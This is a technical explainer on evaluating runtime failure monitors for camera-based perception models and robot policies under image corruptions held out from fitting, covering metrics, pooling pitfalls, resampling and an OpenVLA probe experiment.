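# Detecting perception failures under input corruptions the monitor was not fitted on

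## What is a failure monitor, and when is a corruption unseen?

A failure monitor is a small program that runs beside a perception model or a robot policy and warns when the output of that model or policy is likely to be wrong. Cars, mobile robots and surgical video systems rely on perception models to interpret camera images, and these models lose accuracy when noise, blur, fog or dirt degrades the images. Engineers often build the monitor from examples of past failures, but they can collect or simulate only some of the conditions in which the system will later operate.

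Suppose a car's camera model marks the drivable road in each frame and does this well in clear air. Its engineers worry about mud, so they record frames with part of the lens blocked, note where the model goes wrong, and fit a monitor on those frames. Then the car drives into fog. The far edge of the road fades, and the model's output is wrong again. If the monitor's score rises with dark patches in the image, it will stay low in fog and the monitor will raise no alarm. If the score rises when the road outline breaks up or jumps between frames, it may well rise in fog too. The two monitors can look equally good on blocked frames. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) makes the same point about robot policies, that only a test on changes held out of the fitting data can show whether a monitor detects a coming failure or just recognises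 the disturbance used to fit it.

### The parts of a monitor

The base model is the model being monitored. Its parameters stay frozen while the monitor is built and run. The monitor computes a single score from quantities available at run time and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold.

*Beyond Uncertainty* (Pham, Cao and Huynh, 2026) gives an example of a monitor for robotic surgery, where the base model outlines instruments in video. The monitor computes 22 numbers for every frame. Seven describe the model's confidence, six the shape of the predicted outline, five how the outline changed from earlier frames, and four the quality of the image, such as brightness and sharpness. A classifier made of many small decision trees combines the 22 numbers into a score between 0 and 1.

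Fitting such a classifier requires a definition of failure. Pham and colleagues use intersection-over-union, the area shared by the predicted and true outlines divided by the total area they cover. They count a frame as a failure when this ratio falls below 0.5 or, in a stricter version, below 0.75. A robot policy has no outline to compare, so Mahato and Ren work backwards from the end of the task. They study OpenVLA, an open model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. In each failed attempt, they find the first moment when the robot takes the wrong object, drops something or stops making progress. If none of these happens, they use the time limit. The monitor should score high on the steps shortly before that moment.

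Both definitions need information that is available only in the laboratory. Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021) stress in their survey, *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception*, that a deployed robot has no correct answers to check against. The monitor therefore has to infer failure from indirect signs.

*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) sorts monitors by the data they use. Some read the raw image. An autoencoder, for example, is a network that learns to compress and rebuild normal images. It rebuilds abnormal ones badly, so the size of the error serves as the score. Other monitors read the hidden layers of the base model, as Mahato and Ren do. Output monitors use the model's confidence, or check whether a detected object flickers in and out of successive frames. A monitor can also use a second sensor,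 comparing the predicted road with laser range measurements. This choice affects how a monitor responds to unseen corruptions. Fog alters the raw image whether or not the base model copes with it, but an output monitor can react only after the fog has disturbed the output.

Detecting a bad image and detecting a failure are separate tasks, because the base model may handle a foggy frame correctly and get a clear one wrong. Ferreira and colleagues argue that researchers should judge monitors by how well they find wrong outputs, since how unusual an input is does not reliably indicate whether it is dangerous.

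Most research on monitors does not cover how a system should respond to an alarm. The survey by Ferreira and colleagues describes the usual options and their drawbacks. A simpler controller can take over, but for many tasks nobody knows how to build one that works without learned perception. Handing control to a human driver is hazardous when a fast reaction is needed, and emergency braking can itself be dangerous on a motorway. Aslam (2026), in *Connected Dependability Cage*, proposes a more gradual scheme for automated vehicles, in which two monitors can trigger the system to reconfigure itself or reduce its functions step by step, ending in a minimal-risk manoeuvre such as a controlled stop. In some cases software can repair the image, for example by removing haze, but only if the system can identify the cause of the problem, which is difficult when its builders did not anticipate the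 corruption.

### Fitting, tuning and calibration

Fitting sets the score's parameters from data. In the surgical example, the decision trees learn during fitting which combinations of the 22 numbers are associated with failure.

Tuning means choosing which features to include, which hidden layer to read, what kind of classifier to use, and which of several finished monitors to keep. Calibration sets the alarm threshold. A lower threshold catches more failures but produces more false alarms. Pham and colleagues set theirs on data held out from fitting, to keep the share of missed failures below a target. Mahato and Ren set theirs at the 95th percentile of scores from undisturbed runs, so about one undisturbed step in twenty scores above it.

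A corruption can leak in at any of these steps, though only the leak at fitting is obvious. Suppose the engineers of the road model fit the monitor on blocked frames alone, but try ten versions and keep the one that does best in fog. They fitted no parameters on foggy frames, but the fog result is still too favourable because they used it to choose the monitor. Mahato and Ren report a milder form of the problem. They read three of OpenVLA's 32 layers and had no documented rule, fixed in advance, for choosing among them, so they give results for all three and do not treat the best one as independently selected.

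Calibration is even easier to overlook. Pham and colleagues also compute a separate threshold for each level of degradation, which requires degraded frames at every level. Any corruption used to produce those frames is no longer unseen, even if the score itself was not fitted on it.

Outlier detection, a related field, had the same problem earlier. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, observed that the outliers used to train a detector may differ from those that occur in use, and that evaluations with only two datasets can give optimistic results. They proposed an evaluation with three datasets. For a failure monitor, a corruption is unseen in the strict sense only if it was not used in fitting, tuning or calibration.

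### What counts as a corruption

A corruption changes the input and leaves the correct answer as it was. A pedestrian in fog is still a pedestrian. The standard format for testing this comes from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, who applied computer-generated damage to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The result, ImageNet-C, has 15 main types in four families:

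- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each type comes at five severities, which makes 75 corruptions in all. Severity is a setting of the program that generates the damage, so it can be compared within a type but not between types. Fog at severity 3 can hide far more than a brightness change at severity 3. Hendrycks and Dietterich correct for this by dividing a model's errors on each type by those of AlexNet, an older image classifier.

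They also supply four extra types for tuning, one per family: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation. They warn that fitting on the main types would lead researchers to overestimate a model's robustness.

The definition needs a qualification for robot policies, because a corruption leaves the task unchanged at each step but can change what happens later. Mahato and Ren cover part of the image with a black rectangle, shift the image, or rescale its colours, and leave the simulated world and the instruction untouched. But the robot acts on the altered image, so it may end up somewhere it would not otherwise have gone.

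A new object class is a different problem from a corruption because the right answer is not on the model's list of classes. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a dog crossing the road in front of a model that has no dog class. A clearer image or a backup camera would not help that model identify the dog, whereas better input may recover the right answer under a corruption.

Unlike a corruption, an attack is designed to make the model fail, for instance by painting lines on a road that the model will take for lane markings. Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness to each for a model *f* and an image *x* with correct label *y*. Robustness to corruptions is the probability that *f*(*c*(*x*)) = *y*, averaged over a set of corruptions *c*. Robustness to attack is the lowest probability that *f*(*x* + *δ*) = *y* over all changes *δ* smaller than a fixed limit. The average covers corruptions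 that don't depend on the model, so good performance on fog and noise is not evidence that the model can withstand changes chosen to make it fail.

### Degrees of "unseen"

Testing a monitor on fog after fitting it on a blocked lens is a fairly demanding case. According to *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019), ImageNet-C contains several noises and blurs but no occlusion, so a blocked lens lies outside its main types. The closest match is spatter, one of the extra types, which imitates rain or mud on the lens. Other cases are less or more demanding, and the table lists them roughly from the weakest sense of "unseen" to the strongest.

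| In the fitting data | In use | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| Light fog | Dense fog | The severity |
| Gaussian noise | Shot noise | The type, within one family |
| Blocked lens | Fog | The family |
| Fog and motion blur, on separate images | Fog and motion blur together | The combination |
| Computer-generated fog | Fog on a road | Real weather in place of synthetic |

The order is only a rough guide, because the families group corruptions by name and origin, not by their effect on a model. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) showed this with image classifiers in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. They trained models on altered images that did not include motion blur, then tested them on motion blur. Models trained on geometric changes did much better than a model trained on clean images, while models trained on colour changes gained nothing.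 The geometric training probably helped because it overlaid shifted copies of an image, which look like blur, so motion blur was not new to those models even though it had been excluded by name.

Mintun and colleagues then measured how similar each test corruption was to the alterations in the training set. They described each alteration by the average shift it causes in a trained network's internal features, and took the distance from the test corruption to the nearest training alteration. For 12 of the 15 corruption types, classifiers made clearly fewer errors when this distance was small, with brightness a notable exception. The experiment tested classifiers, not monitors, but it is a reason to ask how closely a supposedly unseen corruption resembles the fitting data. Even within a family, training on one corruption may not help with another. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier work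 in which training on one type of blur did not prepare a network for other blurs.

Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023), in *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, note that rain, fog and bright sun can occur together, while most tests apply one corruption at a time. They trained classifiers on clean images and six single corruptions, then tested them on 160 combinations of two to six corruptions. Because the order in which they are applied matters, six corruptions already give 30 different pairs, and no fitting set can cover all the longer chains.

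Real weather is the hardest corruption to imitate synthetically. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) studies models that label every pixel of a street scene, comparing their accuracy under synthetic corruptions with their accuracy on photographs taken in bad weather. Across models, the correlation between the two was 0.87 for snow but only 0.35 for fog. Surprisingly, synthetic frost tracked real fog better than synthetic fog did, with a correlation of 0.68. These figures describe base models, and a monitor might do better or worse, but they are reason enough not to treat a monitor fitted on synthetic fog as if it had been fitted on real fog.

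A corruption that is new to the monitor may still be familiar to the base model. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) shows that most ImageNet-C corruptions occur in the huge collections of web images on which current vision models train. A monitor that reads the internal features of such a model may benefit from this exposure even if its own fitting data contained no fog, for example. The paper introduces six deliberately strange distortions, including mosaics of small pictures and checkerboards of light and dark. These are more likely to be new to the base model, but they resemble nothing that a road camera will encounter. In this report, "unseen" means only that the monitor was not fitted on the corruption.

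### Three ways to fit a monitor

The simplest approach is to fit the monitor on one corruption. Mahato and Ren fit theirs on images with a black rectangle, then run it with unchanged parameters on shifted and recoloured images. As in the road example, the score may follow the look of the one corruption it was built on.

Fitting on several corruptions should make that shortcut less useful, because no single appearance is then associated with failure. Pham and colleagues use six types: Gaussian blur, motion blur, Gaussian noise, brightness, contrast and JPEG compression. They fit on five, test on the sixth, and repeat this for each type. Leaving out Gaussian noise is a stricter test than leaving out motion blur, because it removes the only noise from the fitting data, while Gaussian blur remains when motion blur is left out.

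The remaining option is to fit the monitor on clean data only, so every corruption is unseen. Such a monitor usually scores how far an input lies from the clean data, so it needs no examples of failure and no list of likely corruptions. However, the base model can still be right about an unfamiliar input. Pham and colleagues test a variant that avoids this weakness. They fit their failure classifier on clean frames, using the few mistakes that the base model makes on them.

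## How is a monitor's performance on an unseen corruption measured?

An evaluator first has to decide whether the monitor should detect degraded inputs or wrong outputs. If it should detect degraded inputs, a good monitor raises alarms on foggy frames and none on clear ones. Otherwise, every wrong output counts as a positive, whatever the image looked like.

Which of two monitors scores better can depend on whether they are scored on detecting corrupted inputs or wrong outputs. Suppose a road model gets 5 of 100 clear frames and 30 of 100 foggy frames wrong. A monitor that flags exactly the foggy frames detects fog perfectly, but as a failure monitor it misses 5 of the 35 wrong outputs and raises 70 false alarms. A second monitor that flags exactly the 35 wrong outputs detects failures perfectly but finds only 30 of the 100 foggy frames.

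### Degraded input or wrong output

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that a monitor should be tested on how well it detects the model's wrong outputs. Much of the literature on clean-only monitors instead tests out-of-distribution detection, the task of finding inputs that differ from the training data. According to the paper, this task became a stand-in for finding errors because researchers assumed that a model is reliable on inputs that resemble its training data and unreliable on others. Where that assumption fails, an out-of-distribution detector rejects correct outputs, which makes the system less available, or lets errors through.

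Another objection is that "out of distribution" has no clear boundary. In one example, brightening the test images lowered a classifier's accuracy by about 13% but left more than 80% of its predictions correct. The person who builds the test decides whether those images count as abnormal.

To measure how much is lost when out-of-distribution detection stands in for error detection, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector. They combined each of three collections of small images with nine sets of abnormal inputs: three with new object classes, three with corruptions (brightness, blur and pixelation) and three with attacks. Testing two networks on each of the 27 combinations gave 54 scenarios. Because they knew which images were abnormal, they could flag exactly those and count how many of the network's errors were among them.

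New classes are the most favourable case, because the network misclassifies every image from them. Even there, the flawless detector missed more than 7% of the errors in the median scenario. It did worse on corruptions and attacks, and it rejected many corrupted images that the network had classified correctly.

Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors over the 54 scenarios, using a statistical test of whether one method consistently beats another. The ranking depended on whether the target was errors or abnormal inputs. A monitor called Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the internal features of normal images and flags anything that falls outside, clearly caught the largest share of errors but not the largest share of abnormal inputs. The benefit of ReAct, which clips unusually large internal values before computing a score, was also easiest to see when errors were the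 target. The other five monitors need a threshold. For each, the study used the threshold that best balanced missed errors and wrong rejections, so it does not show how well thresholds fixed in advance would have worked.

The two targets agree on every image only if the base model gets every corrupted image wrong and every clean image right. They differ most at mild severities, where the model still gets many corrupted images right.

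Counting degraded inputs has practical advantages. The labels do not depend on the base model, so they stay valid after retraining, and nobody needs to know the correct answer for each image. But when the correct answers are known, counting the model's errors instead takes little extra work. Ferreira and colleagues note that the test images stay the same and only their labels as positive or negative change.

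### Miss rates, false alarms and ranking metrics

When the monitor's target is failure, the miss rate is the share of failures it does not flag, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs it flags. Both rates depend on the alarm threshold.

Ranking metrics summarise all thresholds at once. The most common is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of failures caught against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-failure, with ties counted as half. A score unrelated to failure gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.

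AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, and recall is the share of failures caught. Ferreira and colleagues prefer AUPRC to AUROC when failures are much rarer or much more common than correct outputs. But AUPRC is hard to compare across corruptions because its chance level equals the share of failures in the data. If a monitor has a 10% miss rate and a 10% false-alarm rate, and 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, it raises 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, a precision of 32%. If 500 are wrong, the same monitor raises 450 correct alarms and 50 false ones, a precision of 90%. A higher AUPRC on dense fog than on light fog may therefore only reflect the larger number of failures.

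The false-alarm rate at 95% detection describes one point on the curve. The evaluator lowers the threshold until the monitor catches 95% of the failures, then reports the share of correct outputs that raise an alarm. Some papers instead report the share of failures caught when 95% of correct outputs pass. For an unseen corruption, the evaluator can find the 95% point only with labelled failures from that corruption, which the builders of a deployed monitor would not have. The rate therefore describes how well the score separates failures from correct outputs, but does not predict the error rates at a threshold set beforehand.

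Safety engineers also want to know how much danger remains, which depends on how often the base model fails. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposed three metrics for this: safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost. When each image counts separately, these are the shares of all images on which the monitor catches a failure, misses a failure and rejects a correct output, respectively.

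Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, applied these metrics to a model that finds the runway in images taken during landing. They corrupted 2,212 test images with five types of damage at three severities and ran two monitors, both fitted on clean training images. The input monitor measures brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges, and raises an alarm if any of the four is unusual. The feature monitor reads the layer just before the model's output and compares it with the values that accompany correct detections. Dividing the published shares by the number of failures and of correct outputs gives these rates:

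| Corruption and severity | Images the model gets wrong | Input monitor: miss rate | Input monitor: false-alarm rate | Feature monitor: miss rate | Feature monitor: false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, 1 | 28% | 15% | 80% | 77% | 12% |
| Defocus blur, 1 | 25% | 70% | 35% | 78% | 11% |
| Fog, 3 | 29% | 4% | 94% | 73% | 13% |
| Gaussian noise, 1 | 32% | 0% | 99.7% | 88% | 17% |

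A monitor that raises alarms at random has a miss rate and a false-alarm rate that add up to 100%, and a useful one has a lower sum. The input monitor's sums range from 95% to 105%. It detects noise and dense fog very well, but within any one of these conditions its alarms barely indicate which images the model gets wrong. The feature monitor misses most failures, but its sums for brightness, blur and fog are between 85% and 89%, so its alarms identify failures better than chance. Under Gaussian noise it does slightly worse than chance.

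Dario and colleagues consider the input monitor effective and accept its many rejections because, they argue, such corruptions are rare in practice. That policy is reasonable for an aircraft that can stop relying on the camera in fog, but it means the monitor is detecting fog, and its residual hazard is low because it rejects nearly everything.

These metrics all treat wrong outputs the same. Ferreira and colleagues point out that missing a pedestrian can be catastrophic, while mistaking a tree for a street lamp may not affect how the car drives. They describe simulations that run the same driving scenario with and without the monitor and count the accidents avoided and the needless interventions. These tests are closed-loop, because the system's actions change its later inputs. Ferreira and colleagues cite work in which open-loop tests, which replay fixed recordings, failed to reveal several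 safety violations that appeared in simulation.

### Corruptions that cause no failures

AUROC compares failures with non-failures, so it needs at least one of each. If a base model makes no mistakes in light fog, AUROC is undefined for that corruption. The miss rate and recall, which AUPRC needs, are also undefined because both divide by the number of failures. Only the false-alarm rate can still be computed. If every output fails, the miss rate can be computed, but AUROC and the false-alarm rate cannot.

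Researchers usually drop such groups from the average. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026), a study of tissue images, calculates AUROC within clusters of similar diagnoses and excludes any cluster that contains only one class. For failure monitors, this practice excludes the corruptions that the base model handles best, where there are no failures to detect and a monitor can only raise false alarms. If the base model never fails in light fog, a monitor that raises constant alarms there will not have a lower averaged AUROC. Researchers can address this by reporting the number of failures next to every AUROC, and the false-alarm rate for corruptions that caused no failures.

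AUROC is undefined when there are no failures and unreliable when there are very few. With one failure among 100 outputs, AUROC is the share of the other 99 that the monitor scored lower than the failure, so the result depends heavily on a single output's score.

*When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) sets out a test plan for language models. Where a task has only one class, the plan marks the metric as undefined and keeps every row of data. It rules out creating the missing class by moving examples between splits or loosening the definition of failure.

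### How pooling can mislead

Evaluators often avoid empty groups by pooling all corruptions and computing one AUROC, but this can make a useless score look good. Suppose corruption A makes 90 of 100 outputs fail and corruption B makes 10 of 100 fail. A monitor gives every image with corruption A a score of 1 and every image with corruption B a score of 0. Within each corruption all scores are tied, so AUROC is 0.50. The pooled data contain 100 failures and 100 non-failures, which form 10,000 pairs:

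| Failure from | Non-failure from | Number of pairs | Order of the scores | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 90 × 90 = 8,100 | right | 8,100 |
| A | A | 90 × 10 = 900 | tied | 450 |
| B | B | 10 × 90 = 900 | tied | 450 |
| B | A | 10 × 10 = 100 | wrong | 0 |

The credit adds up to 9,000, so the pooled AUROC is 0.90. The monitor indicates only which corruption is present, so all of its apparent skill comes from the difference in failure rates between A and B.

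With this information, a car that encounters only A and B could raise an alarm whenever A is present, catching 90% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 10%. But the score cannot identify the 10 good outputs under A or the 10 bad ones under B, and the monitor has no failure rate for a third corruption.

Pooling can also hide a good score. Sudjianto and Liu (2025) explain in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* that AUROC is calculated over pairs and does not add up over groups, so inconsistent scores between groups can lower the pooled AUROC even when the score works well within each group. Movahhedrad and colleagues construct an extreme case in which half the outputs in every group fail, and the score is four times the group's number, plus one if the output failed. This score separates failures perfectly within every group, but its ranking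 between groups depends only on their numbers. With 15 equally common groups, its pooled AUROC is 0.53.

A simple check is to compute AUROC within each corruption, average the results weighted by number of images, and subtract the pooled AUROC from that average. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* does this for its diagnosis clusters and expresses the loss as a fraction of the pooled performance above chance. In the example with A and B, the within-corruption average is 0.50 and the difference is −0.40, a loss of 100% of the pooled performance above chance.

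Pooling severities causes the same problem as pooling corruption types. A score that only measures how degraded an image is will look good on data that mix light and heavy damage, because heavy damage causes more failures. In the vision experiment by Movahhedrad and colleagues, one image classifier's error rate ranged from 24.7% under the mildest brightness change to 93.0% under the strongest impulse noise.

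### Does the better score stay better when the mix changes?

A benchmark contains its corruptions in fixed, usually equal, proportions, but a camera on the road will encounter some other mix. Movahhedrad and colleagues ask whether the better of two scores on a benchmark would remain better under every possible mix of the same corruptions.

Let *q*(*g*) be the share of images with corruption *g*, π(*g*) the failure rate under it, and *p* the overall failure rate. Let *d*(*g*, *h*) be the advantage of the first score over the second in ranking a failure from *g* above a non-failure from *h*. The difference in pooled AUROC is then the sum, over all pairs of *g* and *h*, of

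*q*(*g*) *q*(*h*) π(*g*) (1 − π(*h*)) *d*(*g*, *h*) / (*p*(1 − *p*)).

Testing each corruption separately measures only the terms where *g* and *h* are the same. A score can do better than another on all of those terms and still do worse overall, because the cross terms, where *g* and *h* differ, may be negative, and their weight depends on the mix of corruptions.

Comparing two scores on pairs of corruptions doesn't show which is better on a larger mix either. In a constructed example with three corruptions, the first score has an AUROC of 1 within each corruption, and the second has an AUROC of 0.708 on any mix. The first score's AUROC is 0.75 on an even mix of two corruptions but only 0.667 on an even mix of all three.

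Their audit therefore searches for the mix that is worst for the apparent winner. The comparison is certified if a proven lower bound on the difference is zero or more for every mix. It is a reversal if the search finds a mix in which the other score wins. Otherwise, the comparison remains unresolved.

An exact search is feasible with four groups. With 15, the audit evaluates a grid of mixes whose shares are all multiples of 1/*m*, then corrects for the mixes between grid points. If the smallest difference on the grid is γ and the largest difference within a single corruption is *b*, the true minimum is at least (*m*γ − *b*) / (*m* − 1). For example, with *m* = 4 and *b* = 0.05, a grid minimum of 0.02 gives a bound of 0.01, which certifies the comparison. A grid minimum of 0.01 gives a bound just below zero, so the comparison stays unresolved even though the first score was better at every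 grid point.

The vision experiment used one frozen image classifier, 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the 15 main corruption types of ImageNet-C and three of the five severities. It tested four scores computed from the classifier's own outputs, including its highest class probability and the margin between its top two classes. Comparing all six pairs of scores at each severity gave 18 comparisons. Movahhedrad and colleagues picked the winner of each comparison on one set of photographs and ran the audit on another.

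With the corruptions grouped into four families (noise, blur, weather and digital damage), one score won in every family in 15 of the 18 comparisons, and the audit certified all 15. With each of the 15 corruption types as its own group, one score won in every type in 14 comparisons. The audit certified 10 of these, left 3 unresolved and found 1 reversal at the highest severity, where the apparent winner trailed by at least 0.05 in one mix.

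So among these scores, one that won under every corruption usually also won under any mix of them. This held less often in a second dataset of 11,019 answers from a language model, where the scores predicted wrong answers in four question-answering tasks. In 239 comparisons, one score won in all four tasks, but 66 of these results reversed under some mix of the tasks. Replacing each score by its rank within its task removed all 66 reversals. But ranking requires sample data from every corruption or task, so a corruption treated this way would no longer be unseen.

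The audit covers new proportions of the fifteen known corruptions, and Movahhedrad and colleagues make no claim about any other type. Some of the mixes are also unrealistic for driving, such as one in which impulse noise damages half the images and JPEG compression damages the other half. They say that the range of mixes for a deployed system needs to be justified by information from outside the data, such as how often it rains where the car will drive.

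### What each test protocol can show

To learn about an unseen corruption, an evaluator has to hold one back. There are four common protocols, and they support different conclusions.

| Protocol | Fitting data | Test data | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| One type to another | One corruption | A different corruption | The score carries over from the first to the second |
| Leave-one-corruption-out | All types but one | The type left out | The other types prepared the monitor for this one |
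| Severity extrapolation | Some severities of a type | Other severities of that type | The score still works as a known corruption gets stronger or weaker |
| Clean-only | Undegraded data | Any corruption | The monitor needs no examples of corruption |

Fitting a monitor on one corruption type and testing it on another gives the clearest view of what it has learned, because only one corruption could have shaped it. The OpenVLA study by Mahato and Ren uses this design. Each result holds for only one pair in one direction, since a monitor fitted on noise may work on blur while one fitted on blur fails on noise. Fifteen types give 210 ordered pairs, and a paper that reports two or three of them may have picked easy ones.

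Leave-one-corruption-out, which Pham and colleagues use in their surgical study, is closer to how an engineer would work than fitting on a single corruption, since an engineer with examples of six would not fit on only one. It needs one round per corruption type. The average over rounds can hide a type on which the monitor fails completely, so the reported results should include the worst round. A fair comparison with a monitor fitted on one type uses the same number of fitting images for both, because otherwise the gain may come from more data rather than more variety.

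Severity extrapolation is the weakest evidence about new conditions, because the monitor was fitted on the same corruption at other severities. It is still useful in practice, since engineers can often collect data in light rain but not in a cloudburst. Failure rates change sharply with severity. In the runway experiment by Dario and colleagues, the model failed on 32%, 60% and 82% of images as Gaussian noise increased. AUPRC would rise across these noise levels even for a monitor that scored images at random.

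If a monitor is fitted only on clean data, an evaluator can test that same monitor on any number of corruptions, as long as none of them is used for tuning or calibration either.

In 2018, Shafaei and colleagues proposed a three-dataset evaluation that tests outlier detectors on different outliers from those used to set them up. It fits a method on normal images, sets the threshold that best separates normal images from one set of outliers, and then measures accuracy on a different set of outliers. It repeats this for every choice of the two outlier sets and averages the results. The test always contains equal numbers of normal images and outliers, so a method cannot gain by guessing the more common class. Shafaei and colleagues compared 308 such combinations of three datasets with 46 ordinary tests that used the same outliers for setup and testing, and found the ordinary tests misleading.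 A plain classifier trained to tell normal images from one outlier set could easily overfit to that set. The evaluation was designed for detecting unusual inputs rather than wrong outputs, but failure monitors need the same separation between setup and test data.

A low AUROC on an unseen corruption may mean that the monitor did not generalize to it, or that failures under that corruption are hard for any monitor to detect. Fitting a second monitor of the same design on that corruption, and testing it on separate images, helps to distinguish the two. If the second monitor scores 0.90 and the first 0.65, most of the loss comes from the first not having seen the corruption. If both score 0.65, more varied fitting data will probably not help.

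### Why whole sequences should be resampled

A video camera may record 30 frames per second, and each looks almost the same as the one before. If the base model loses the road edge in one frame, it will probably lose it in the next, and the monitor's score will barely change. Ten thousand frames from 20 drives therefore contain far less information than ten thousand unrelated photographs.

Correlation between frames from the same drive widens the margin of error. Suppose a monitor misses 20% of 10,000 failed frames. If the frames were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 19% to 21%. Now suppose the frames come from 20 drives with 500 failed frames each, and the monitor either catches all the failures in a drive or misses them all. There are then only 20 independent results, and the interval runs from roughly 2% to 38%. Real data lie between these extremes, so a three-point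 difference between two monitors may be due to chance even if it looks decisive when the frames are treated as independent.

The remedy is to resample whole sequences. If there are 20 drives, the evaluator draws 20 at random with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all, and takes every frame of each drawn drive. The evaluator then computes the metric on this new dataset and repeats the procedure a few thousand times. The spread of the results shows how much the metric depends on which drives were in the test. For a robot, the evaluator resamples whole episodes, each of which is one attempt at the task. Some resamples may contain no failures, which leaves AUROC undefined, and the evaluator should report how many there were.

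For metrics based on counts, *Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) gives a formula for the confidence interval. The formula uses how far the outcome counts in each cluster, such as a patient or a video, deviate from what the overall rates would predict. If errors come in runs, the counts deviate further and the interval widens. In the paper's simulations, these intervals contained the true value about as often as they should, while methods that ignored the clusters underestimated the uncertainty.

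The formula works for miss and false-alarm rates, but it assumes many independent clusters and the same underlying error rates throughout. Pooling data from easy and hard corruptions breaks the second assumption, so it is safer to apply the formula to each corruption separately. The formula also does not cover rates of exactly 0% or 100%. If a monitor missed nothing in a small test, for example, the formula would give its miss rate zero uncertainty.

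Artificially corrupting a photograph creates another kind of cluster, because the foggy, noisy and blurred versions all show the same scene, and a scene that is difficult in fog is often difficult in noise. Movahhedrad and colleagues therefore keep all versions of an image together when they divide the data and when they resample it.

If neighbouring frames are split between the fitting and test data, the monitor is tested on near copies of its fitting data. Dario and colleagues found images of the same runway too similar to divide at random, so they put 22 runways in the training set and 5 others in the validation set, and tested on 79 more. The 5 validation runways supplied 1,458 images, but they provide only five cases for judging how results vary from runway to runway.

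Resampling drives or photographs shows how much a result might change with other scenes under the same corruptions, but not how much it might change under another corruption. Benchmark designers choose the corruption types rather than sampling them at random from everything that can happen to a camera, so a narrow confidence interval around the average of six types does not indicate how the monitor would perform on a seventh.

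## What happens when a monitor fitted on one corruption meets another?

Mahato and Ren fitted a failure monitor on a robot's partly blocked camera images, then ran it unchanged on shifted images. Its AUROC fell from 0.972 to 0.689, which is still above chance. A third corruption, a colour change, caused no failures, so it gave no result. The experiment is small, and its design makes it hard to say how much of the drop the new corruption caused.

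### The OpenVLA experiment

The base model was a version of OpenVLA fine-tuned for LIBERO-10, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. Mahato and Ren ran 20 episodes of each of five tasks, for 100 episodes per condition. They tested clean images and three corruptions, each at a single strength setting of 0.35. The corruptions were occlusion (a black rectangle), camera jitter (a shifted image with the exposed edge filled in black) and colour shift (rescaled colours).

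At every step they recorded a vector *h* of activations from inside one layer of the frozen policy, with separate runs for layers 8, 10 and 16.

The labels depend on τ, the step at which a failed episode went wrong. A step *t* lies in the pre-failure window, and counts as a positive, if

0 ≤ τ − *t* ≤ *K*.

Mahato and Ren set *K* to 20 for fitting. As negatives, they used every step of the successful episodes and any step more than 3*K* steps before a failure. They left out the steps in between, where the right label is doubtful.

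They fitted two monitors on the occluded episodes. The simpler one, the mean-difference direction, averages the activations within each episode. If *f* is the mean over failed episodes and *g* the mean over successful ones, then

*v* = (*f* − *g*) / ‖*f* − *g*‖, and score = *h* · *v*.

The score is high when the policy's activations point towards those of the failed episodes. This monitor uses the outcome of each episode but not the time of failure.

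The other monitor, a logistic probe, learns from the step labels:

score = σ(*w* · (*h* − *m*)/*s* + *b*).

Here *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of each activation in the fitting data, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Fitting sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*, so the probe can learn to distinguish the last steps before a failure from earlier ones.

### Results on the three corruptions

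The policy succeeded in 57 of 100 clean episodes and 17 of 100 occluded ones. Mahato and Ren then tested how well the monitors ranked steps within failed episodes, this time with a 15-step window. At layer 16 the results were:

| Monitor | Occlusion: AUROC | Occlusion: AUPRC | Camera jitter: AUROC | Camera jitter: AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic probe | 0.972 | 0.352 | 0.689 | 0.062 |
| Mean-difference direction | 0.654 | 0.057 | 0.635 | 0.051 |

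The logistic probe kept about 40% of its advantage over chance. The direction kept nearly 90% of its advantage, but that advantage was small to begin with. On occlusion, the probe's AUROC was 0.952 at layer 8 and 0.801 at layer 10, so the result also depends on the choice of layer.

With a 15-step window in an episode of several hundred steps, chance-level AUPRC is a few per cent, so the probe's 0.062 on camera jitter is not far above chance. Most of its alarms would be false at almost any threshold.

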